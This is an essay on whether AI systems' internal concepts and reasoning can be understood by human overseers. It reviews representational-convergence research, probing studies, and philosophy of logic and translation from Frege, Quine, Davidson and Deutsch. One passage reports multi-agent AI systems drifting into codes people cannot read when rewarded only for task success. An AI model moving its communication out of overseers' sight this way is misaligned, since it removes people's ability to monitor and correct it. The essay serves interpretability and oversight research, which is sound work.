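*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known empirical version of the argument. It proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will recover a model of that world. Huh and colleagues gave reasons to expect convergence as models grow. Each extra task rules out some ways of representing the data, so fewer remain for a model that does many tasks. A larger model is also more likely to be able to learn the best one.

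They could draw on earlier experiments. In model stitching, for example, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple adapter. The combined network often works well, which means the two networks represent their inputs compatibly at that point. Another team found what they called Rosetta Neurons, which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. But the evidence was already mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner list studies in which separately trained vision networks had features that others lacked, and in which different training runs of one language model generalised differently.

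To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model's activations determine which ten images are most similar to a given image. The language model's activations determine which ten captions are most similar to that image's caption. The score for the image is the share of items that appear on both lists, and averaging over all the images gives the models' overall score:

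s = (1 / nk) · Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)|

Here n is the number of image-caption pairs, k is the length of each list, and Nₖᴬ(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in model A. Identical arrangements would score 1, and unrelated ones about k/n, or 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more test tasks resembled each other more. The best match between vision and language scored only 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. This overlap is far above chance, but it falls well short of a shared model of reality.

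### What survived recalibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to the world. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities among all pairs of items at once, gives a positive score even to random, unrelated activations, and this chance score rises with the number of activations per layer. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

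Their correction shuffles the captions so that each image is paired with a random caption, then repeats the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows the range of scores that chance alone can produce. They choose a threshold τ near the top of that range and convert the original score s into max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)). The corrected score is 0 when s is at or below τ, and still 1 for a perfect match.

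After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which items are close to each other, but not in how far apart items are or how the whole collection is laid out. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

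Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. With only about a thousand images to choose from, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may just be the few other vehicles in the collection. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The larger collection contained closer matches, and the nearest neighbours were cars in the same pose for a vision model but captions about the same make of car for a language model. Agreement held steady only when Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists of neighbours to always cover the nearest 1% of the collection. Two models trained on the same kind of data did not lose agreement in this way. The reported improvement in agreement as language models get stronger also levelled off among recent models.

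Researchers still disagree about whether models converge at the global scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) argues that models share global relations as well as local ones, though not distances. Its evidence is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item in a collection. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that about 88% of the links the models share just join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence mostly repeats the local result. Shi, Han and colleagues also question the correction that removed the global trend. On one family of language models, the correction turned a strong rise in CKA with model size into a strong fall, which they attribute to the search for the best layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, in the middle or at the end, the correction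 did not reverse the trend. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Shi and colleagues attribute the drop in the larger collection at least partly to the shorter distances that ten neighbours then cover. This is compatible with the view of Koepke and colleagues that shorter distances test finer agreement. The evidence so far suggests that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text group things into similar broad categories but arrange them differently inside those categories. An overseer often needs the finer distinctions. For example, a radiologist who wants to know why a network separated two lung scans gains little from learning that it groups lung scans together.

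### Whether the same features turn up twice

These scores compare whole arrangements of items. A more direct test of shared concepts would list each network's features and check which ones match. Sparse autoencoders produce such lists, but the lists depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same activations of the same language model, changing only the random starting values. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Some autoencoder designs were more consistent than others.

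The language model was identical each time, so the differences must come from the method. This weakens evidence on both sides of the debate. Two networks may have the same concepts even if they yield different lists of features, and a feature that nobody can interpret may be an accident of one autoencoder's training. Features that reappear across autoencoders are better candidates for machine concepts.

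### How people's categories compare with the machine's

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on how people sort things into categories such as birds and furniture. The models' groupings broadly matched the human ones, but the models were poor at capturing how typical people consider each member of a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The models' categories also compressed information more efficiently than the human ones. People seem to accept some inefficiency in exchange for categories that are richer and easier to adapt to context.

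This is a problem for the argument from a shared world. People and models had both learned about birds and furniture, and summarising what they learned was useful to both, but their summaries differed. A concept has to suit its user's purposes as well as fit the world, and a person may need to catch a bird, draw it or tell a child about it.

The world also constrains some concepts more than others. The University of Chicago's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an advanced system is unlikely to abandon the features people use to recognise dogs or tables, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog or a table. But scientists have repeatedly replaced the concepts of fundamental physics, and a more capable system might replace them again. People also invent concepts for particular activities, such as the pawn in chess. A machine that works on problems people have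 never tackled may invent specialised concepts of its own.

Chess provides a test because players have names for many of its strategic ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They trained probes to detect six such ideas, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away. The best probes were about 80 to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically dropped to between 50 and 65% by the fifteenth of the network's 18 layers. Probes trained on ordinary chess also did worse on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces.

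Lomasov and colleagues interpret their results as the later layers drifting towards alien representations, but less dramatic explanations also fit. Early layers stay close to a description of the board, so a probe may be computing who controls the centre from that description rather than finding the concept in the network. Later layers select a move, and by then the network may have discarded a concept it has already used, or stored it in a form the probes could not detect. The study does show that human concepts get harder to find in the layers closest to the decision, where an overseer would most like to find them.

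### Why agreement among machines is not enough

Even if future experiments removed all these doubts and showed that every capable network has the same concepts, it would not follow that people share them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two systems could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description. Similarly, many insects see the same ultraviolet markings on flowers, but people cannot see them.

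The agreement also would not show that the world alone led the networks to learn these concepts. Current networks have similar architectures, and developers train nearly all of them by gradient descent on photographs, text and other records that people made. Any of these similarities could make the networks resemble one another. The human origin of the data gives some reason to expect familiar concepts, but that reason depends on the choice of training material and would be weaker for a network trained on radio signals or protein sequences.

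Similarity scores leave out the content of a concept, too. Two networks could have identical lists of neighbours for every image without anyone knowing what made those images neighbours. To find out whether people share the concept, researchers have to include people in the comparison. Huh and colleagues cite some studies that did this, in which networks matched people's judgements of which images look alike, or matched recordings of brain activity. These results concern things people already perceive. The gardener's case suggests what to try when people do not yet share a concept. A camera with the right filter can show her the markings, and she can then test whether she can predict where a bee will land.

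## The argument from the universality of logic and explanation

A gardener cannot see the ultraviolet markings on a flower, but she can follow an argument about them. For example, she can understand that if every flower with a dark centre in ultraviolet light attracts bees, and this flower has one, then this flower attracts bees. If all reasoning worked like this, people could follow a machine's reasoning without sharing its architecture or training data.

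Philosophers have reached this idea in different ways. Gottlob Frege held that the laws of logic bind every thinker, which suggests that people could check any sound reasoning if it were broken into small enough steps. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson started from translation, and Davidson concluded that people could never have grounds for treating something as a language unless they could interpret most of it. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can understand anything that has an explanation.

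### Frege's logical aliens

Frege, a German mathematician, tried in the 1890s to derive arithmetic from logic alone. The translators' introduction to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (2013), an English edition of his work, lists what he needed: a few basic laws of logic, a few indisputable rules of inference, suitable definitions, and proofs without gaps. Readers of such a proof don't have to trust the author's intuition, because a stated rule justifies every step.

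Someone who doubts that the sum of two even numbers is always even can check this one step at a time. An even number is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), and that is twice a whole number. Each step is hard to reject, and by the end she has accepted what she doubted. Perhaps someone could lay out a machine's reasoning in the same way, however clever the machine was.

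That would not help if the machine had a different logic. Some of Frege's contemporaries thought the laws of logic describe how people normally think. On their view, other beings could have other laws. Frege replied that they had confused what is true with what people take to be true. "Every object is identical with itself" neither implies nor follows from "In 1893, people find it impossible to regard an object as different from itself." Only the second statement refers to people and a date.

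Frege then imagined meeting beings who think differently from people. It did not trouble him that they might have to reach slowly, by induction, a truth that people see at once. But if their laws of thought contradicted human ones and led to opposite results, his opponents could say only that one set of laws holds for people and another for these beings. Frege said he would call their thinking a previously unknown kind of madness, and that anyone who cares about truth will want to know which side is right.

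Conant (1991) explains in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* why this question is awkward for Frege's opponents. To ask it, they would need a standard of truth that doesn't depend on how either group thinks. Without one, they cannot claim that their own theory of logic is true, only that people like them can't help believing it. They also have trouble saying that the aliens disagree with anyone. Two judgments conflict when they cannot both be true, which is a logical relation. If the opponents give up that relation, the aliens' remarks merely differ from human ones without contradicting them.

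Frege did not claim to have proved that such beings are impossible. He admitted that logic can justify a law only by deriving it from other laws, so it cannot justify the most basic ones. People can suppose that beings somewhere reject the law of identity, but they cannot suppose that those beings are right.

For an overseer, this guarantee covers only correct reasoning. Whether a machine's conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who is checking it or how intelligent the machine is. But a step can look correct to a careful reader and still be wrong. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege that Frege's system led to a contradiction, and the fault lay in one of the basic laws he had chosen carefully.

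Real disagreements about logic have been less extreme than the one Frege imagined with his aliens. Intuitionist mathematicians, for example, do not accept as a general law that every statement is either true or false. Other mathematicians can still follow their proofs without difficulty, so disputing a law of logic does not by itself make someone's reasoning impossible to follow.

### Computation that may not be inference

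A network's calculation already consists of small steps that any schoolchild would accept, such as multiplying two numbers or replacing a negative sum with zero. Dividing it further doesn't help an overseer, who wants steps that are reasons, such as "the patient has a fever, and an infection would explain it". A network may reach its output without any such reasons.

Suppose a bank's network adds up thousands of small weights for each card payment and flags the payment when the total passes a threshold. The addition may be correct, but it does not consist of premises that entail a conclusion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some models rely on a collection of faulty heuristics or have memorised answers, and a memorised answer has no derivation to explain.

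A defender of Frege's approach could reply that weighing evidence is also reasoning, and that probability theory sets standards for it that are as universal as those of logic. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Payments to a new recipient are five times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones, payments at an odd hour four times as common, and payments of a round sum twice as common. If these clues are independent within each group, a payment with all of them has odds of fraud of

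(1 : 999) × 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 : 999,

or a probability of about 4%. Adding the logarithms of these numbers gives the same result, so a network that adds up weights could be doing exactly this, and an overseer could go through the clues one by one.

This is a good reply for some systems, but nothing in training forces a weight to match such a ratio, and real clues are seldom independent. If there were thousands of clues, the overseer might accept every one and still have no sense of why one payment was over the threshold and another was under it. Some of the clues might also be properties she had no name for.

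### The Tortoise who would not infer

Even where a machine does make inferences, agreement about logic may not be enough to predict them. The reason comes from a comic dialogue of 1895. In it Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise consider a small piece of geometry:

- A: If two things each equal a third thing, they equal one another.
- B: Two sides of this triangle each equal a certain third line.
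- Z: Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles therefore asks him to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it down, but he still doesn't accept Z. He first wants Achilles to write down D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles does so, and the same thing happens again. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

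In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to Carroll's dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) write that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now consider it a classic. They usually take it to show that accepting a logical truth is different from drawing an inference. The Tortoise accepts every truth Achilles offers, but each one only lengthens his list of premises. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took the story to show that learning to infer means learning to do something. Frege seems to have respected the same distinction. As Conant points out, Frege wrote his rules of inference in ordinary prose because his symbolic system rested on them and could not express them.

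Two reasoners could therefore accept the same rules of logic and behave quite differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted a little like the Tortoise when it confirmed in its written reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 and then answered that this was incorrect. People also have lapses, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

A machine that never made an invalid step could still be hard to predict. Any set of premises has infinitely many valid consequences, most of them pointless. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese." Logic doesn't determine which consequence a reasoner will draw next, or when it will stop. An overseer who wants to predict a system therefore has to study which inferences it tends to make.

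### Valid steps with unfamiliar concepts

Frege's logic is universal partly because it leaves out what is specific to any one subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic*, Frege sought general laws that apply to any subject matter. Conant explains that these laws therefore do not mention the properties and relations that particular sciences investigate.

An overseer can recognise a valid argument without knowing what it is about. Suppose a medical network's reasoning were translated as "Every cell with property Q becomes cancerous; this cell has Q; so this cell will become cancerous." A pathologist can see that the conclusion follows, but if she doesn't know what Q is, she cannot judge whether the first premise is plausible or identify the next cell that has Q.

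Frege's plan allowed for definitions, and a good definition of Q in familiar terms would add Q to the pathologist's concepts. Whether such a definition exists depends on Q. If the shortest accurate one is a formula over two million pixel values, she could write it down and still not recognise an example of Q. Whole arguments can also be too long to understand, and some machine-made proofs are already far longer than anyone could read.

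### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) explored foreign ways of thinking by imagining a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. She can observe only what they say, what is going on when they say it, and what they agree or disagree with. According to EBSCO's summary of the book, *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine thought that with enough data, time and imagination, she will succeed in writing a translation manual.

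Suppose that, under the translator's manual, the speakers sincerely accept sentences of the form "p and not p". Quine thought this would be a sign of a bad manual, since a mistranslation is much more likely than a whole people who believe plain contradictions. An English speaker may say "it's raining and it isn't" in a faint drizzle, and nobody concludes that she has a strange logic. A sensible translator looks for the reading on which the speaker makes sense, a policy philosophers call the principle of charity.

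Charity makes it easy to find human logic everywhere, which makes finding it less impressive. If the translator rejects every manual that gives the speakers a different logic, she is partly responsible for their agreement with her. Quine acknowledged this in a passage that Davidson later quoted, writing that people are bound to adapt any alien pattern to their own in the process of understanding it. A researcher who labels a network's features in English and reads off a sensible argument should likewise worry that some of the sense may have come from the labels.

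Quine also argued that the translator's evidence does not fully determine the translation. As Darmstadter states the thesis in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, there are several equally legitimate ways to translate any language into another, and for some sentences the translations differ radically, even in whether they are true. In Quine's best-known example, the speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", since the two are always present together.

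Unlike Quine's linguist, who has no access to the speakers' heads, engineers can erase or swap a network's activations and see what changes. This often distinguishes between accounts that fit the network's ordinary behaviour equally well. Even so, several descriptions in human terms may fit all the engineers' experiments, and an overseer who receives only one could mistake its categories for the network's own.

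### Davidson's case against untranslatable schemes

Davidson (1974) went further in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacking the popular idea that another culture or species might organise its experience with concepts that nobody could translate into ours. He assumed that having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, and that two languages express the same scheme if one can translate between them. An alien scheme would then go with a language that nobody could translate into ours.

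Davidson argued that nobody could recognise an untranslatable language as a language. To hear a noise as speech, a listener has to credit the speaker with quite specific beliefs and intentions. For example, a person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright presents himself as believing exactly that. It is hard to see how a listener could ascribe such a specific belief to him without being able to translate his words.

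Davidson argued that a chain of translators would not get round this. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, while the differences add up so that Plutonian cannot be translated into English. But English speakers would know that the Saturnian was translating only through their own translation of what he told them, and Davidson thought they would soon begin to doubt that translation. An overseer who asks one AI model to explain the workings of another has a similar difficulty. If the explanation makes no sense to her, she may not be able to tell whether it is a faithful account of something alien or an invention.

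Davidson also considered a more abstract definition, on which an alien scheme is a set of sentences that are largely true but untranslatable. This requires an idea of truth that is independent of translation, and he thought people had no such idea. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement is a translation of the German sentence. Nobody could write such statements for a language that could not be translated.

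That leaves partial failures of translation, which Davidson illustrates with a conversation about boats. A ketch sails by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the small rear mast. He may have misjudged the mast, or he may use the word "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. But you can reach it only by assuming that he is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat in front of him. Interpretation always needs a large background of agreement. And because we can often redescribe a difference in concepts as a difference in beliefs, no evidence forces us to say that the concepts differ. Davidson concluded that people could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from their own.

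Davidson also rejected the conclusion that all minds think alike. If it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, he wrote, it makes no sense to say that they are all one. He accepted that one language may have words with no counterpart in another, and held that we can see such gaps because we can translate the language around them. His argument therefore leaves room for machine concepts that people lack, as long as they are local exceptions. A single exception could still matter a great deal if a system's decision to act depended on it.

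The argument is most useful where a machine produces language. People interpret a chatbot the way Davidson described, by assuming that most of what it writes is true and means what it seems to mean. The argument has less force for the internal computation, which isn't speech. Someone who followed Davidson might decide that an uninterpretable process inside a network shouldn't be called reasoning. But the process would still produce the diagnosis, and refusing to call it reasoning would not make a hospital any safer.

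Researchers also have evidence that Davidson did not consider, since they can measure what a pattern of activations does without being able to translate it. Conant recounts that René Descartes thought people could know about God's power but not grasp it, just as they can touch a mountain but not put their arms around it. Conant presents this distinction as troubled when it concerns thoughts, because it is unclear how anyone could believe in a thought that makes no sense to them. It seems less troubled for a pattern in a network, because researchers can measure the pattern whether or not it expresses a thought. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also dispute Davidson's argument.

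### People as universal explainers

Deutsch's version of the argument, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), resembles a result about computation that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described an imaginary machine by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. He showed that one machine of this kind can carry out any calculation that any other can, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. An old laptop is slower than a supercomputer, but in principle it can run the same programs. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way with respect to explanations. In his view, other minds might be faster or remember more, but they could not understand anything that people could never understand.

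Ayonrinde and Jaburi based their Principle of Explanatory Optimism on this idea. According to the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence whose knowledge falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". According to the weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both versions as conjectures and do not argue that either is true.

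They argue that interpretability research needs the weak principle to be true. If most of what matters in a network were beyond human understanding, researchers could not explain it, and people might come to live in a world built on knowledge that no human has. That is a good reason to find out whether the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

The argument is also hard to test in its present form. Nobody has defined the explanatory complexity class, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave both the definition and the proof to future work. If the class were defined to contain only what people can explain, the strong principle would be true by definition and no guide to any particular network. The weak principle depends on how one measures "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained, which could mislead an overseer. Bad behavior in one conversation in a million would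 barely affect this share, even though the overseer might need to foresee that conversation more than any other.

### A forward pass by hand

Computational universality, unlike the explanatory kind, is well established, and it covers people as well as machines. Schut's imaginary person, who would need hundreds of years for one forward pass through a small language model, could in principle work through a larger one too. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each token. (Some large models leave most of their weights idle at any one time.) Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so one token requires about 200 billion operations. A year has about 31.6 million seconds. At one operation a second, with no sleep, the calculation would take

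200,000,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 6,300 years.

A million people who divided the work perfectly could finish in two days and eight hours, but none of them would know why the model favoured one word over another. Neither would a person who lived long enough to do the whole calculation alone. She could reproduce the model's behaviour, but she could not predict its response to a different prompt without starting the calculation again.

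Defenders of universality can fairly reply that people would come to understand a long computation by using tools and finding abstractions that shorten it, not by doing the arithmetic. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time would take more than eleven days at one addition a second. Someone who notices that the numbers form pairs with the same sum (1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999 and so on) only needs to multiply 500,000 by 1,000,001. She gets the answer in under a minute, knows why it is right, and can do the same for any other list of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pendulum, where an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of observations.

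This answers the objection about time, provided that a suitable abstraction exists. The strong principle assumes that people will have enough time, memory aids, cognitive tools and good, concise explanations, but it is doubtful that they will have such explanations. Universality does not guarantee them, because most conceivable objects have no concise description. Strings of ones and zeros are an example. Each bit cut from the maximum length of a description more than halves the number of possible descriptions, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

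The optimists' best argument is that trained networks have structure, unlike random strings. When researchers train a network on randomised data, it can memorise the examples but it doesn't learn to generalise. A network that handles new cases well must have picked up some regularity, and a regularity makes a shorter description possible. But knowing the network's details does not by itself provide that description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that even in physics it is not generally clear whether one can derive the laws of thermodynamics from those of particles.

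The description also has to be short by human standards. Compressing a model with 100 billion weights a hundredfold would still leave a billion numbers, which would take more than 31 years to read at one a second.

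## The case that machine reasoning may be alien

A network might rely on something that has no description short enough for a person to take in. Nobody could then follow that part of its reasoning, even if every step were valid. This is the most serious sense in which people call an AI system alien. They often mean something milder, which would not stop an overseer from understanding the system.

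### Several meanings of "alien"

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as unfamiliar in its origin and its mix of abilities. He calls it "grown more than designed", because developers produce it by repeating a simple optimisation step with enormous computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but he thinks its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". He thinks that nobody can directly compare its intelligence with a person's, and that its capability becomes harder to judge as it overtakes people in more areas. Developers also cannot assume that it will apply human principles to new situations as a person would.

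A system could be alien in all these ways and still use only concepts that people can grasp. A pocket calculator has very uneven abilities, yet engineers understand it completely. Strange goals do not require strange concepts either. A machine whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would be unlike any person, but that goal is easy to state.

An AI system could also produce ideas that people would be unlikely to think of. Pierucci and colleagues cite Artiles and colleagues, who define an "alien space of science" as the coherent research directions that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. Once somebody has written such an idea down, scientists can understand it and test it like any other.

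Pierucci and colleagues suggest a stronger possibility, that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which there is no adequate human concept. They call these xeno-representations. The term is broader than "alien concept" as defined earlier, because it includes distinctions that people have no concept for now but could learn. If a machine had used the concept of natural selection before any person had thought of it, the concept would have been a xeno-representation, even though schoolchildren now learn it. Pierucci and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually understand some xeno-representations.

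### Why a machine might develop unfamiliar concepts

The University of Chicago essay on alien concepts gives several reasons to expect them. There may be many ways to divide the world into concepts, and the way people do it reflects their needs and the structure of their brains. Some concepts may also be more useful than human ones for certain tasks. If reality is very different from the way people picture it, a system that models it more accurately will have concepts less like human ones.

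Developing new concepts takes computing power, and using them can be slow. For example, classical mechanics is more practical than quantum mechanics for predicting where a cannonball will land. But a good abstraction can make a hard problem easy, and according to the essay, the computing power and time required should matter less as systems become more advanced.

The essay illustrates how hard it might be to explain such concepts with the example of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a collection of electronics and struggles to explain how they work. His listeners would have much the same brains as people who study electronics today, but they would lack centuries of background knowledge, which a patient teacher could supply over several years. The example shows that an explanation can take a very long time, which is a serious problem for an overseer who must decide within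 hours, but it does not show that any concept is beyond human understanding.

Pierucci and colleagues describe how training AI systems to cooperate with each other can also produce unfamiliar concepts. They cite experiments in which agents trained together developed codes that worked almost perfectly for their task but were hard for people to interpret. In other experiments, agents started with human language and drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. The code can also influence what the agents represent internally, by strengthening their representations of the attributes their messages use to tell objects apart. Over time, a group of agents might settle on distinctions that help them coordinate but that no person has ever needed.

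This seems a plausible way for xeno-representations to develop. But a code that people cannot read may still refer to ordinary things. Two agents might use an unreadable string of symbols to mean "the red one on the left", and anyone who decoded it would understand it at once.

### What makes 550 a credit score

People may also misunderstand what a machine's outputs mean, even when the outputs look familiar. Cappelen and Dever (2021) introduce this problem in *Making AI Intelligible* with the example of Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. When she asks what the number means, the bank says it represents how creditworthy she is, and she then asks what makes the number mean that.

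The bank shows Lucie a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. It also shows her the input, about 100,000 numbers that describe her finances and social media activity. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number shows about her. The bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself.

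The training history is more informative. The programmers had a database of millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and training adjusted the network until its scores were close to the assessors'. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to predict people's political affiliation or favourite films, so the architecture alone does not determine that 550 is a credit score.

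Metasemantics is the study of what gives words and other signs their meaning. On one well-known theory, the name "Aristotle" refers to a particular man because a chain of uses leads back to him. Other theories appeal to speakers' intentions or to the conventions of a community. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that what gives signs their meaning depends on how people happen to use language, and could have been different. If an AI system has no intentions of its own, for example, something else has to determine what its outputs mean.

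The answer could matter to Lucie, even though the screen would display the same number in each case. If the bank's purpose determines what the score means, 550 means she is a poor credit risk. If the training data determine it, 550 may mean only that a human assessor would have given her about 550, perhaps partly out of prejudice. Or the score might stand for whatever pattern the network responds to in the 100,000 numbers, and that pattern may have no name.

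Developers trained GPT-3, an older language model, partly on text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Cappelen and Dever also consider the more exotic possibility that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" depends on how the archive's software extracts and stores text, in a way that people cannot fully comprehend. They call this an alien metasemantics. It would not necessarily produce alien content, because an unfamiliar mechanism could give a sentence its ordinary meaning.

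Cappelen and Dever's main example of alien content is a town where people have started dying younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and finds a single factor behind the change. The factor is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. It might be an undiscovered disease, which people could name. But it might not fit any human category, and people would then struggle even to say what sort of thing it was. They could still try to learn the category from examples, because they would know that the system was sorting things by whether they had the factor. Cappelen and Dever think that even this clue could be missing if a system drew maps and kept redesigning its own mapping conventions.

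Cappelen and Dever accept that not just anything can give an object meaning. Suppose Alex cites a cluster of quartz crystals on the upper left side of his pet rock as evidence that the rock is saying it is snowing. He has to show that the crystals explain the kinds of things meanings normally explain, such as why the rock's statement would be true in some circumstances and false in others. Claiming that rocks get their meanings in a special way isn't enough. Cappelen and Dever compare this to finding a recession in a society without money, where a slump in barter could count as one but a general need for haircuts could not. By this standard, their suggestion about Common Crawl is incomplete, because they do not show how storing web pages would explain anything that meanings explain.

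### Whether every language can be translated

Davidson would have objected to the idea of alien content, because he denied that people could recognise a wholly untranslatable language. Cappelen and Dever reply that people might recognise an activity as intelligent, and see that it involves sorting objects into categories, even if no human categories match. They also point out that Davidson's interpreter must credit a speaker with beliefs and desires, whereas an AI system may have no desires and only rough analogues of beliefs.

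Davidson could probably accept the point about categories, because he allowed for local gaps in translation. The point about beliefs and desires is more damaging to his argument, but it also makes alien content harder to establish. If a system has neither beliefs nor desires, people need some other reason to think that its outputs mean anything. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what the system is for. If an AI system helps guide the economy, for example, the contents of its outputs might be probability distributions over strategies in certain games. That interpretation would be reasonable if it helped people judge how well the system was doing its job.

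Cappelen and Dever also argue that people could communicate with such a system without an exact translation. One method, which they call bridging, is to find human content that corresponds to the alien content. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, so no descriptive sentence has exactly the same meaning. Still, someone who hears "ouch" as "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters.

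The other method, integration, is to adopt the machine's concept. People could define a new word, "gloobish", as "having whatever feature makes the system's red light flash". This is easy, but it gives them no more understanding than pointing at the light. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as a person's words can get their meaning from experts. They are unsure whether people can defer to a machine in this way. Even if they can, an overseer could use the word correctly in a sentence and still be unable to recognise the next gloobish thing without the light.

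Cappelen and Dever claim only that alien content is possible. They describe the AI systems people have built as "fundamentally different, but not alien", because these systems do familiar jobs, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones.

### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues use mathematics to argue that a network's internal states can differ in far more ways than people could ever describe:

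1. A state is the complete list of activations at one point in a forward pass. Call the set of all possible states Z, and suppose that activations can take any value, so that Z is infinite.
2. A property is any set of states. For example, "the model is representing Paris" corresponds to the set of states in which it is doing so. The properties are therefore all the subsets of Z.
3. A description is a finite string of characters, in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. Someone could number all such strings by listing the shortest ones first, and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection that can be numbered in this way countable. Each string describes at most one property, so the properties that have descriptions are countable too.
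4. The subsets of an infinite set are not countable, as the mathematician Georg Cantor proved. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

Cantor's argument starts by supposing that somebody has a numbered list of all the properties, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We choose a different state for each one, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and define a new property D that includes each of these states exactly when the property with the same number leaves it out. D cannot be P₁, because only one of them includes s₁, and it cannot be P₂, because only one of them includes s₂. D differs from every other property on the list in the same way, so the list was incomplete.

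Real computers store activations with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that every property then has a finite description in principle, since one could list the states that have it. But that list may be far too long. A network with N states has 2ᴺ properties, because each state can have a property or lack it.

Even a very small system has an enormous number of properties. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows 27¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, or about 10¹⁴³. Even if every string, including the gibberish, described a different property, the strings would cover fewer than one property in 10¹⁶⁴.

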